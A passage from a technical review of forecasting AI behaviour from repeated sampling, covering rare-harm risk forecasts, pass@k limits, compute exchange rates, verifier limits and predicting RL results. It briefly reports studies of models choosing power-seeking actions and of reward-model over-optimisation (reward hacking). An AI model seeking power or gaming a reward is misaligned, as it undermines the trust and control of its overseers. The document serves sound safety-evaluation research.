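| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail fit made fewer underestimates, but it probably overestimates risk somewhat, since an unbiased method would be too low about half the time. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail fit's average error by about 0.7 powers of ten but hardly improved the log-normal fit.

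Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, though the probabilities were higher to begin with. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. For the highest probability, the method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal.

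All the forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers split one large pool of generated queries for each behaviour into test and deployment sets. In practice, attackers change their queries in response to what the model does, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. If even one user in 10,000 has an attack unlike anything in the test set, the ten highest test scores provide no information about it. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, but they did not study what happens when the distribution changes. Their simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, while a real deployment can involve billions of queries.

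### The forecast depends on what the sample barely shows

A small sample contains little information about the cases that matter most for these forecasts. Pass@k at large k depends on the hardest problems, and the risk over many queries depends on the few most dangerous queries.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that adding more problems does not generally make up for having too few attempts at each one when estimating pass@k. With one attempt at each problem, the evaluator learns only the average pass rate. If that average is 50%, every problem might have a pass rate of 50%, which would make pass@2 75%. The model might instead always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, which would make pass@2 50%. Adding more problems with one attempt each would not distinguish these cases.

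In general, n attempts per problem let us estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, where p is a problem's pass rate, but pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k. Singh and Singh construct pairs of benchmarks that no evaluation with n attempts per problem can tell apart. For n = 3, one benchmark has pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, while in the other, half the problems have a pass rate of 0.211 and half have 0.789. Both benchmarks produce the same distribution of successes over three attempts per problem, but their failure rates differ with more than three attempts.

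| Attempts | Failure rate, even spread | Failure rate, two pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.000000002% |

A beta-binomial fit would choose the first benchmark because the fit assumes a beta distribution, and the even spread is one. The data don't determine that choice.

How much this matters depends on the benchmark. Singh and Singh used pass rates from the 10,000-attempt data of Brown and colleagues to calculate how precisely 16 attempts per problem could predict the failure rate after 1,000, assuming no noise from a limited number of problems. In four combinations of model and task, the highest failure rate compatible with the results was 1.5 to 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to about 3% on MATH. An actual benchmark of 128 problems would give less precise predictions because it is too small to give such exact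 counts.

The beta-binomial's worst prediction was on GSM8K, where it understated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. Llama 3 70B had a pass rate of 0.13% on one problem and above 20% on all the other 126. A smooth curve that fits the easy problems assigns almost no probability to a problem that hard. The true failure rate was only about 0.2%, so the mistake is tiny in percentage points and would barely affect the squared errors that Kazdan and colleagues report. But an estimate of how many problems remained unsolved would be far too low.

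Geneticists have a similar problem when they predict how many new genetic variants a larger study would find. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features (2014)* compared five methods, and fitting a beta distribution did worse than two methods that do not describe the whole distribution with a few parameters.

Without any assumption about the distribution of success rates across problems, the bounds are wide. If a share q of problems remains unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number k of attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q. For example, if 10% are unsolved after 16 attempts, between 1% and 10% will be unsolved after 32, and between practically zero and 10% after 1,000.

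Even 10,000 attempts per problem can be too few to predict the results of a million. Llama 3 70B never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in that many attempts. The data are compatible with a pass rate on those 87 problems of either exactly zero or about 1 in 20,000. The average failure rate across all 140 problems after 1,000 attempts is 71% under the first assumption and 68% under the second. After a million attempts, however, the first assumption leaves 62% of the problems unsolved, while the second leaves practically none.

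Some problems also look hard only because they are badly graded. The only GSM8K problem that Llama 3 70B never solved in the original data had a wrong reference answer. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues ran the supplied correct solutions through the tests and found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one of them. On SWE-bench Lite, 11% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution, so a wrong solution might pass with enough retries. The forecast depends heavily on the problems with few or no successes, so an evaluator should check their grading by hand before fitting anything.

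## Best-of-n sampling as a stand-in for a larger model

Evaluators may treat what a model can do with many attempts as a preview of what a model with more training could do. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) argue that extra inference compute should let current frontier models match, on some tasks, a model larger than any that exists. Evaluators could then anticipate capabilities before they become available at scale.

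Whether best-of-n sampling can stand in for a larger model depends on the exchange rate, meaning how much more inference compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. But a good rate is of little use if adding inference compute soon stops substituting for training compute, or if the sampled model and the larger one get the same score by solving different problems.

### Early measurements

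Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the rate at which training compute can replace search compute in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents, which learn by playing against themselves and choose each move by searching a tree of possible continuations, and tested the trained agents with trees of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute, until the tree was down to one position.

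An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of its Hex games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. With two draws against one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two wins two thirds of the time. If Hex worked like this, more compute would only give an agent more candidate strategies to choose from, much like best-of-n with a perfect verifier. Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence. The agents also used tree search, in which earlier results determine where to look next, whereas best-of-n draws samples independently.

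Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended this work, and found that the rate at which search can replace training depends on how well the agent already plays. About 40 times more search replaced 10 times more training for weak agents, while about 13 times more search replaced 40 times more training for strong ones. Agents that played perfectly showed no tradeoff between search and training.

AlphaCode draws many candidate solutions to a programming problem and filters them. In curves fitted to its published results, about 28 times more inference compute could replace ten times more training compute when the filter could submit ten programs per problem. Extra inference compute could not replace more training than that, because the filter often discards the correct program, so drawing still more samples helps little.

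Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, which assumes a perfect verifier. By this measure, extra inference could replace much more training than with ten submissions. At small scales, 1,000 to 10,000 times more inference replaced 100 times more training. When accuracy was close to perfect, a million times more inference replaced 10,000 times more training. Each tenfold increase in training still took at least as much extra inference to replace as it did with ten submissions. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in the pass@k figures, which extrapolate the curve over twice the range of the data. In results from Minerva, a maths model, even pass@k levelled off.

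### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many kinds of improvement by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much training compute would have to increase to match a technique's benefit. The definition assumes that the models with and without the technique both make the best use of their training compute.

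Davidson and colleagues used published results, not their own experiments, to estimate each technique's gain, meaning how many times more training would improve a benchmark score by the same amount. They often looked for cases in which a smaller model with the technique outscored a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Using a verifier to choose among 100 candidate answers gave a gain of more than 26 on a maths benchmark, but took about 200 times the inference compute. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times more training, because extra training tends to help with a wider range of tasks.

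Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* provides a curve that can convert an increase in score into an equivalent increase in training compute. Above 10^24 operations of training compute, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. If best-of-n sampling raises a model's score from 50% to 56%, the 6-point improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(6/12), or about 3.2. If the improvement is uncertain by 3 points in either direction, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.6.

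That range leaves out the uncertainty in the curve. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer and to use better methods, so the curve probably overstates the effect of compute. With a flatter curve, the same 6 points would correspond to a larger increase in compute.

### Against a model 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 500 MATH problems to compare a version of Google's PaLM 2 that was given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once.

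To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute. Let X be the small model's pretraining compute and Y its ordinary inference compute over its lifetime. A model M times larger costs M(X + Y). If the small model multiplies its inference by m, it costs X + mY, so the totals are equal when

$$m = M + (M-1)\frac{X}{Y}$$

Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and inference about 2, so X/Y is three times the ratio of pretraining tokens to inference tokens. With M = 14, the formula gives these budgets for the three workloads in the study:

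| Inference tokens per pretraining token | Inference multiplier for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258x |
| 0.79 | 63x |
| 22 | 16x |

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty groups by the small model's pass rate, estimated from 2,048 samples per question. Extra inference generally worked better than a larger model on easy and medium questions, or when the developer expected to generate few tokens, while the larger model generally did better on hard questions and under heavy use. In the hardest group, none of their search methods made much progress.

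The researchers also used better methods than plain best-of-n. The small model either searched for a solution step by step, guided by a reward model, or revised its earlier answers. With settings chosen for each difficulty group, these methods matched the performance of best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute.

For a forecaster, results on the hardest questions matter more than the comparison at equal budgets, since an evaluator might be willing to use 258 times the normal inference compute for an early look at the next model's abilities. A new ability would be most noticeable on questions that the present model almost never answers correctly, and extra sampling helped least on those. Snell and colleagues conclude that more pretraining is likely the better way to make progress on them.

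*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a well-chosen sampling strategy, outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The best strategy depended heavily on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. This result on one maths benchmark therefore doesn't show that sampling can make up for a 405-fold difference in size in general.

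### Reasoning models and Ord's rule

The measurements up to 2024 mostly predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models can spend extra inference compute on one long attempt instead of many short ones. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for early reasoning models on GPQA and two maths benchmarks. It compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, so the gain reflects both o1's additional RL training and its longer answers.

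Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that each tenfold increase in inference raises a model's effective training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times more inference would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Ord gives a range of 0.5 to 1 for the factor, so the result could be between 10^26 and 10^28. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord adds that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so the full 10,000-fold increase may not be usable.

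A newer estimate comes from a fellowship project with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped public benchmark results by training compute and the number of tokens the models produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

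The ratio of the two token counts is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is an arithmetic error. A difference of 1.4 would have matched Ord's factor of 0.7 almost exactly. The correct difference corresponds to a factor of 0.86, which is still within Ord's range and close to Jones's result for Hex.

Even the corrected figure is imprecise, because each compute group spans half an order of magnitude. Models from the two groups could differ in training compute by 3 to 32 times, and at those extremes the factor would be 0.43 or 1.3. Averaging makes the extremes unlikely, but the training compute of most closed models is also an estimate.

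The smaller model also uses less compute per token. If ten times more training compute goes with about 3.2 times more parameters, as in a conventional compute-optimal design, each token from the larger model takes about 3.2 times as much compute. The smaller model's 14.4-fold increase in tokens is then only a 4.5-fold increase in inference compute, a much better rate than any of the older estimates for language models.

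The table converts the main estimates to the same form, assuming a constant rate within each one.

| Estimate | Extra inference that replaces 10x training | Extra training that 10x inference replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15x | 7.1x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode with ten submissions | 28x | 4.9x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode pass@k at small scales | 32x to 100x | 3.2x to 4.6x |
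| Davidson and colleagues, verifier on maths | at most 42x | at least 4.1x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA (tokens, corrected) | 14x | 7.3x |
| Ord's rule | 27x (10x to 100x) | 5x (3.2x to 10x) |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Ord based the rule on work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, who reused Jones's data. Only the AlphaCode and verifier rows involve sampling many answers and choosing among them. Ruiloba Portilla measured the length of reasoning and left repeated sampling to future work, so the GPQA result is not direct evidence about best-of-n.

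### What the verifier does to the exchange

A simple model shows why the exchange can stop. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a verifier that accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The system submits a random accepted answer, and fails if there is none. For a problem with pass rate p, the probability that the verifier accepts any one sample is s = τp + f(1 − p). The probability of submitting a correct answer after n independent samples is then

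$$S_n = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^n\right]$$

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and the fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More samples push the bracket towards 1 but leave the fraction unchanged. For example, suppose p is 1%, τ is 90% and f is 1%.

| Samples | Pass@n | Success with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
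| 10 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 41% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 48% |

With ten samples, the verifier is nearly as good as a perfect one, but by 1,000 its success rate has stopped improving. On a harder problem with a pass rate of 0.01%, the same verifier can't succeed more than 0.9% of the time, because almost everything it accepts is wrong.

Good unit tests rarely accept a wrong program, so f is close to zero and best-of-n approaches pass@n. Very hard problems need even stricter tests, though. If the tests accept one wrong program in 10,000 and the model's pass rate is also 1 in 10,000, about half of the accepted programs are wrong. The faulty tests that Brown and colleagues found in SWE-bench Lite would therefore distort results most on the hardest problems, where a preview of a larger model's capabilities is most valuable.

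Reward models usually make many more mistakes than unit tests, and in Brown and colleagues' experiments on MATH they captured very little of the growth in pass@k. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) measured how well several reward models separate correct from incorrect samples by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MATH500, the best scored 0.76 and the next best 0.60. In another test, on problems with pass rates below 20%, the scores were no better than chance, between 0.44 and 0.52.

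An informative reward model can still waste most of the samples. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) assumes that an answer's true quality and its verifier score are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. Choosing the highest-scoring answer improves expected quality by ρ times what a perfect verifier would achieve with the same samples. With ten samples, a perfect verifier selects an answer that is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 570 samples to match this, because its top score must be 3.08 standard deviations above the mean. In a synthetic test where these assumptions did not hold, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's improvement with 4,096 samples.

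### When more samples make answers worse

In practice, extra samples can do harm, although in that model they always help a little. The highest-scoring answer may exploit a flaw in the reward model, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study of reward models (2022) is the usual reference for the effect, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites it for the finding that output quality can fall when n is too large.

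Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the decline by comparing the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers. They show that when n is large, an incorrect answer can get the highest score even if incorrect answers score lower on average, provided their scores vary enough.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 59%. But only about 6% of answers that score above 4 are correct. The highest-scoring of 300 answers almost always scores above 4, so it is nearly always wrong. An evaluator who tried only two samples would see an improvement and might expect more samples to raise accuracy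 further.

Snell and colleagues saw signs of over-optimisation in their experiments. A reward model trained on another group's data was so easy to exploit that they trained a new one. Even with the new one, step-by-step search became less accurate on easy questions as its budget grew, although best-of-n did not. Some of the solutions from the search ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

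Changing the verifier can change the result as much as changing the model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a verifier to judge individual steps, instead of only final answers, gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 on a maths benchmark without using more compute at inference. Because a best-of-n score depends on both the model and the verifier, evaluators who use one to predict a larger model's performance should report which verifier they used.

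### Predicting the gain from best-of-n

Since the gain varies so much, evaluators might want to predict it before using a reward model to score every answer. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this kind of prediction on 56 combinations of model, training method and task. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the tasks were maths and programming. Each model answered 200 questions 64 times at each of three temperatures, and the gain was its best-of-64 accuracy minus its average single-try accuracy.

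Zhang and Li's predictor uses four statistics: two measure how much a model's answers to the same question agree, one measures how much the answers vary in length, and one records how early the first correct answer appears. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the measured gains. The average entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they are spread, did just as well alone (0.889 against 0.890) on the 50 combinations where Zhang and Li compared the two directly. This makes sense, because if a model gives the same answer 64 times, the reward model has nothing to choose between.

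An earlier version of the predictor, which used 18 statistics, had no correlation with the gains from majority voting. When Zhang and Li fitted it without programming tasks and then tested it on them, the correlation was −0.56, so it tended to rank the models in the wrong order. For programs, their measure of agreement compared only function names and argument lists, which can match even when the programs behave differently.

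The method is mainly useful for screening many candidates, because it doesn't save much for a single model. Generating the answers took 6 to 12 minutes on a graphics processor and scoring them took about 30 minutes, but the predictor first needed measured gains for about 19 combinations. It also predicts how much the same model gains from 64 attempts, so an evaluator would still need a way to convert that gain into an equivalent increase in model size to say anything about a larger model.

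### Equal scores can hide different abilities

The exchange rate varies between tasks even for closely related models. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times more training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate comes from only two reasoning-effort settings, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a single exchange rate would not fit both benchmarks.

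Sampling also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. If a question depends on an obscure fact that was missing from the training data or that the model didn't retain, even 1,000 samples will only be guesses. A larger model may have learned the fact. For this reason, Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate for most language tasks excludes those that need specific factual knowledge. It also excludes very narrow skills such as rhyming.

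Two models with the same total score may have solved different problems. Suppose a small model with 100 attempts and a large model with one attempt both solve 60 problems out of 100. They may have solved the same 60, or have as few as 20 in common. Jones compared playing strength, and the AlphaCode and GPQA conversions match overall scores, so none of these results can distinguish the two cases. Snell and colleagues come closer by dividing questions into five difficulty groups and showing that extra inference and extra parameters help with different questions. But they compared accuracy within each group, and two models with the same accuracy in a group could still have solved different questions.

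An evaluator could check this by recording both models' pass rates on every problem, then comparing the overlap in the problems they solve to the overlap between two runs of the same model. Pairs of existing models would be enough for a first test.

The two models would also differ in reliability. A small model with a 2% pass rate on a problem has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A larger model that solves it 87% of the time on the first try is far more useful to someone who can't check the answers, or for whom each failure is harmful. The sampled score predicts the larger model's performance only for users who have a good verifier and can tolerate failed attempts.

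A success from repeated sampling is therefore more informative than a failure. If a small model sometimes solves a problem and strict tests confirm the solution, a modest rise in the pass rate would make success routine, and Hu and colleagues found that pass rates generally rose with model size. If the small model fails all 1,000 attempts, a larger model might still succeed, as the results on the hardest MATH questions suggest. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities should be especially careful not to treat such a failure as evidence that the next model will be safe.

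## Sampling a model before reinforcement learning to predict it afterwards

Repeated sampling is more closely related to reinforcement learning (RL) than to using a larger model. RL trains on answers that the model samples, so if the model never samples a correct answer, there is none to reinforce. Sampling a model many times before RL therefore gives an idea of which correct answers RL could reinforce, using a fraction of the compute of the RL run.

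### The odds formula

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, write the objective for one question as

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here y is an answer sampled from the model π, R(y) is its reward, and π_ref is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The constant β sets the penalty per nat.

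The best possible trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For a problem with pass rate p before RL and p′ afterwards, this means

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

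RL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same constant on every problem. With β at about 0.145, the constant is 1,000.

| Pass rate before RL | Pass rate after RL | Pass@1,000 before RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | almost 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The values in the last two columns are close, which is the theoretical reason to expect pass@k at a large k to predict the result of RL. Pass@1 is much less informative, because models with the same pass@1 can differ in coverage. Suppose two models both score 1% with one attempt. The first always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the others, while the second has a 1% pass rate on every problem. With a factor of 1,000, the first model still scores 1% after RL and the second scores 91%.

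Best-of-n sampling with a perfect verifier does something very similar. It moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones and leaves the proportions within each group as they were, so on any single problem it matches the RL optimum for some value of β. The distance it moves has a simple limit. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability density at u by n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the picked answers gives

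$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is exact if no two answers have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. It comes to 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. Raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.91 takes 3.9 nats. Raising one from 0.000001 to 0.9 takes 12.1 nats, more than the 10.5 that best-of-100,000 can move any model. A developer who knows how far RL usually moves a model could use the bound to choose a comparable n. If an imperfect reward model replaces the perfect verifier, both methods are open to the over-optimisation described in the previous section.

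### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the optimum, and a real run may never come close to it. In one large set of experiments described below, the algorithm sampled 16 answers to each training question in each of three passes, 48 in all. At a constant pass rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 48 attempts is 38%. At 0.000001 it is about 1 in 20,000, so the model would almost certainly get no direct reward on that problem.

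In the other direction, RL goes through many rounds, each sampling from the model the last one produced, so one early success makes the next more likely. The penalty limits the total in the formula, but Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods drop it. Without it there is no fixed factor, and the outcome depends on whether the model produces any successes and how long training lasts. Even with a penalty, a developer can start a second run from the trained model and measure the penalty from there. Two runs with a factor of 1,000 each multiply the odds by a million, which raises a pass rate of 0.000001 to about 0.5.

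The result also depends on what the developer rewards. Matrenok and colleagues derive the optimum for a developer who maximises pass@k instead of the average reward. The factor then becomes exp(k(1 − p′)^(k−1)/β), which is larger for problems that remain hard. With the same β as in the table and k = 2, a pass rate of 0.01 rises to 0.63 instead of 0.91, and one of 0.000001 rises to 0.13 instead of 0.001.

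Most importantly, the formula treats every problem separately, as if the model had trained on it. Evaluators usually care about problems outside the training set, where any improvement has to transfer from other problems. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured this transfer for factual questions. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer without written reasoning, and removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training data. Before RL, they sampled 128 answers to each test question. They then took the questions that each model had got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, and checked how many it got right after RL.

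| Correct answers among 128 samples before RL | Share of questions answered correctly after RL |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The pass rate before RL predicted success afterwards, even on questions the model never trained on. RL seems to have improved recall in general, and most of all for the facts the model could already recall most easily. Questions with a measured pass rate of zero, in the top row, may still have a true pass rate slightly above zero, since a question with a true pass rate of 0.5% has a better than even chance of producing no correct answer in 128 samples.

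### Why scores after supervised finetuning mislead

Before RL, developers usually put a model through supervised finetuning, where it learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. They then tend to start RL from the version with the highest score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) tested whether that choice is right, using hundreds of models trained from Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B over more than a million GPU hours.

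Kang and colleagues finetuned each version on maths solutions and then trained it with GRPO, a common RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces the ones that do better than the rest. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each RL run took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs, and they did at least four runs for each recipe. The target was the average pass@1 on seven maths benchmarks, from grade-school to olympiad level.

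Scores before and after RL were correlated, but not closely. For Llama, a linear prediction from the scores before RL explained 43% of the variation in scores after it. Two behaviors in particular raised scores before RL more than scores after it.

Mistral's score before RL kept improving for up to four passes over the same finetuning data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. On MATH-500, Llama versions trained on more varied data without repetition scored 5% lower than the others before RL and 5.94% higher after it. In most experiments, though, two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

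The other was choosing the shortest solutions. These are closest to what the model would already write, so it learns them quickly and its score rises fast. Models finetuned on randomly chosen solutions improved more slowly but scored much higher after RL. This is worrying because Kang and colleagues say that many methods for selecting finetuning data favour simple or similar examples.

Qwen3 was the most extreme case. In one comparison, every kind of finetuning raised its score substantially. After RL, the versions finetuned on the longest solutions, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest, beat the version that had not been finetuned, while the rest did worse.

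### How much better pass@k and held-out loss predict

Kang and colleagues also measured the finetuned models' pass@64, estimated from 256 samples per problem, and their held-out loss, which is the loss on solutions from the finetuning dataset that the models had not trained on. This loss eventually rises when a model trains on the same examples too many times, and the more it rose, the less RL improved the model.

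Kang and colleagues ran two kinds of comparison between versions of a model. In the first, they trained all versions on the same dataset but varied the number of examples and passes. In the second, they varied which examples they selected. The table gives two measures of accuracy. The first is the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores after RL. The second is the R² when a straight line fitted to about half of the versions is used to predict the others.

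| Comparison | Versions | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset | 16 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| Mistral, same dataset | 10 | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Llama, different selections | 17 | 0.69 / 0.58 | not comparable | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Mistral, different selections | 12 | 0.70 / 0.73 | not comparable | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Pass@64 beat pass@1 in every row. Held-out loss did about as well as pass@64 for Llama and gave the largest improvement for Mistral, raising R² from 0.29 to 0.79. It only works when all the versions were trained on the same dataset, because otherwise the loss also reflects how much the held-out solutions resemble each version's training data. Averaging the two predictions helped for Llama but not for Mistral.

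(The main results give an R² of 0.57 for Llama's pass@1 in the first row. That figure matches a fit to only 5 of the 16 versions, and the even split in the appendix gives 0.64.)

The evidence is limited despite the million GPU hours used, because each comparison has only 10 to 17 versions. For Mistral on a single dataset, R² varied between random splits by about 0.32 for pass@64 and 0.38 for pass@1, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.29 is uncertain. The rank correlations for Llama's different selections are averages over three groups with similar training budgets, each containing roughly six versions.

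Kang and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints from each of the repeated RL runs and used the best result as the prediction target. A developer who does only one run will not always get that result, and a recipe that often fails could still score well. The researchers also left Qwen3 out of the prediction tests because its versions scored too similarly after RL, so they did not test the alternatives to ordinary scores on the model where those scores were most misleading.

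These results are still the best evidence that repeated sampling can guide a decision about RL. If a developer only wants to choose a starting point, Kang and colleagues suggest discarding versions with both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@k. Predicting the score after RL takes more work, because the developer has to run RL on a few versions to fit the line. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, especially for long answers, although the extrapolation methods described earlier could reduce it.

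### Choosing between pretrained models

Developers face a similar choice earlier, when they compare small pretrained models to decide on a training strategy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, trained 12 small models with different strategies, such as different learning rate schedules, and then gave them all the same supervised finetuning, with no RL. They counted how often two models ranked in the opposite order after finetuning.

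With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, half of the pairs swapped places, so the predicted order was no better than chance. With pass@k, the share fell steadily as k increased from 1 to 16, reaching 22.73% (15 of the 66 pairs) at pass@16.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to stability, since 16 answers per problem give a less noisy measurement than one, but that can't be the whole explanation. They drew only 16 samples per problem, so their pass@16 just records whether any sample was correct, which depends heavily on luck when the problem is hard. By their own approximate formula, the variance of pass@16 on a problem with a 1% pass rate is about 190 times that of pass@1 from the same samples. However, pass@16 does give credit for problems that a model rarely solves, and those successes probably contain information about what finetuning can bring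 out.

Repeated sampling was again a poor measure on multiple-choice tests because of guessing. Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently scores rose during pretraining. On CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, tau fell from 0.91 with greedy decoding to 0.30 with pass@4. But on GSM8K, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.72 with pass@16.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, did measure performance after RL. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints, and ran RL on each checkpoint without finetuning it first. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest using pass@k before RL as a low-compute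 test of whether RL will improve a model.

The paper plots the relation but gives no correlation. The relation is also easy to find because later checkpoints are generally better, both before and after RL. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with certain random seeds, and the reported scores come from the runs that worked. An evaluator using the plot would therefore be predicting the score from a successful RL run.

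A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data scored higher than the small model both before and after RL, but it did not gain more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining led to much larger gains from RL on MATH.

### Which problems will improve

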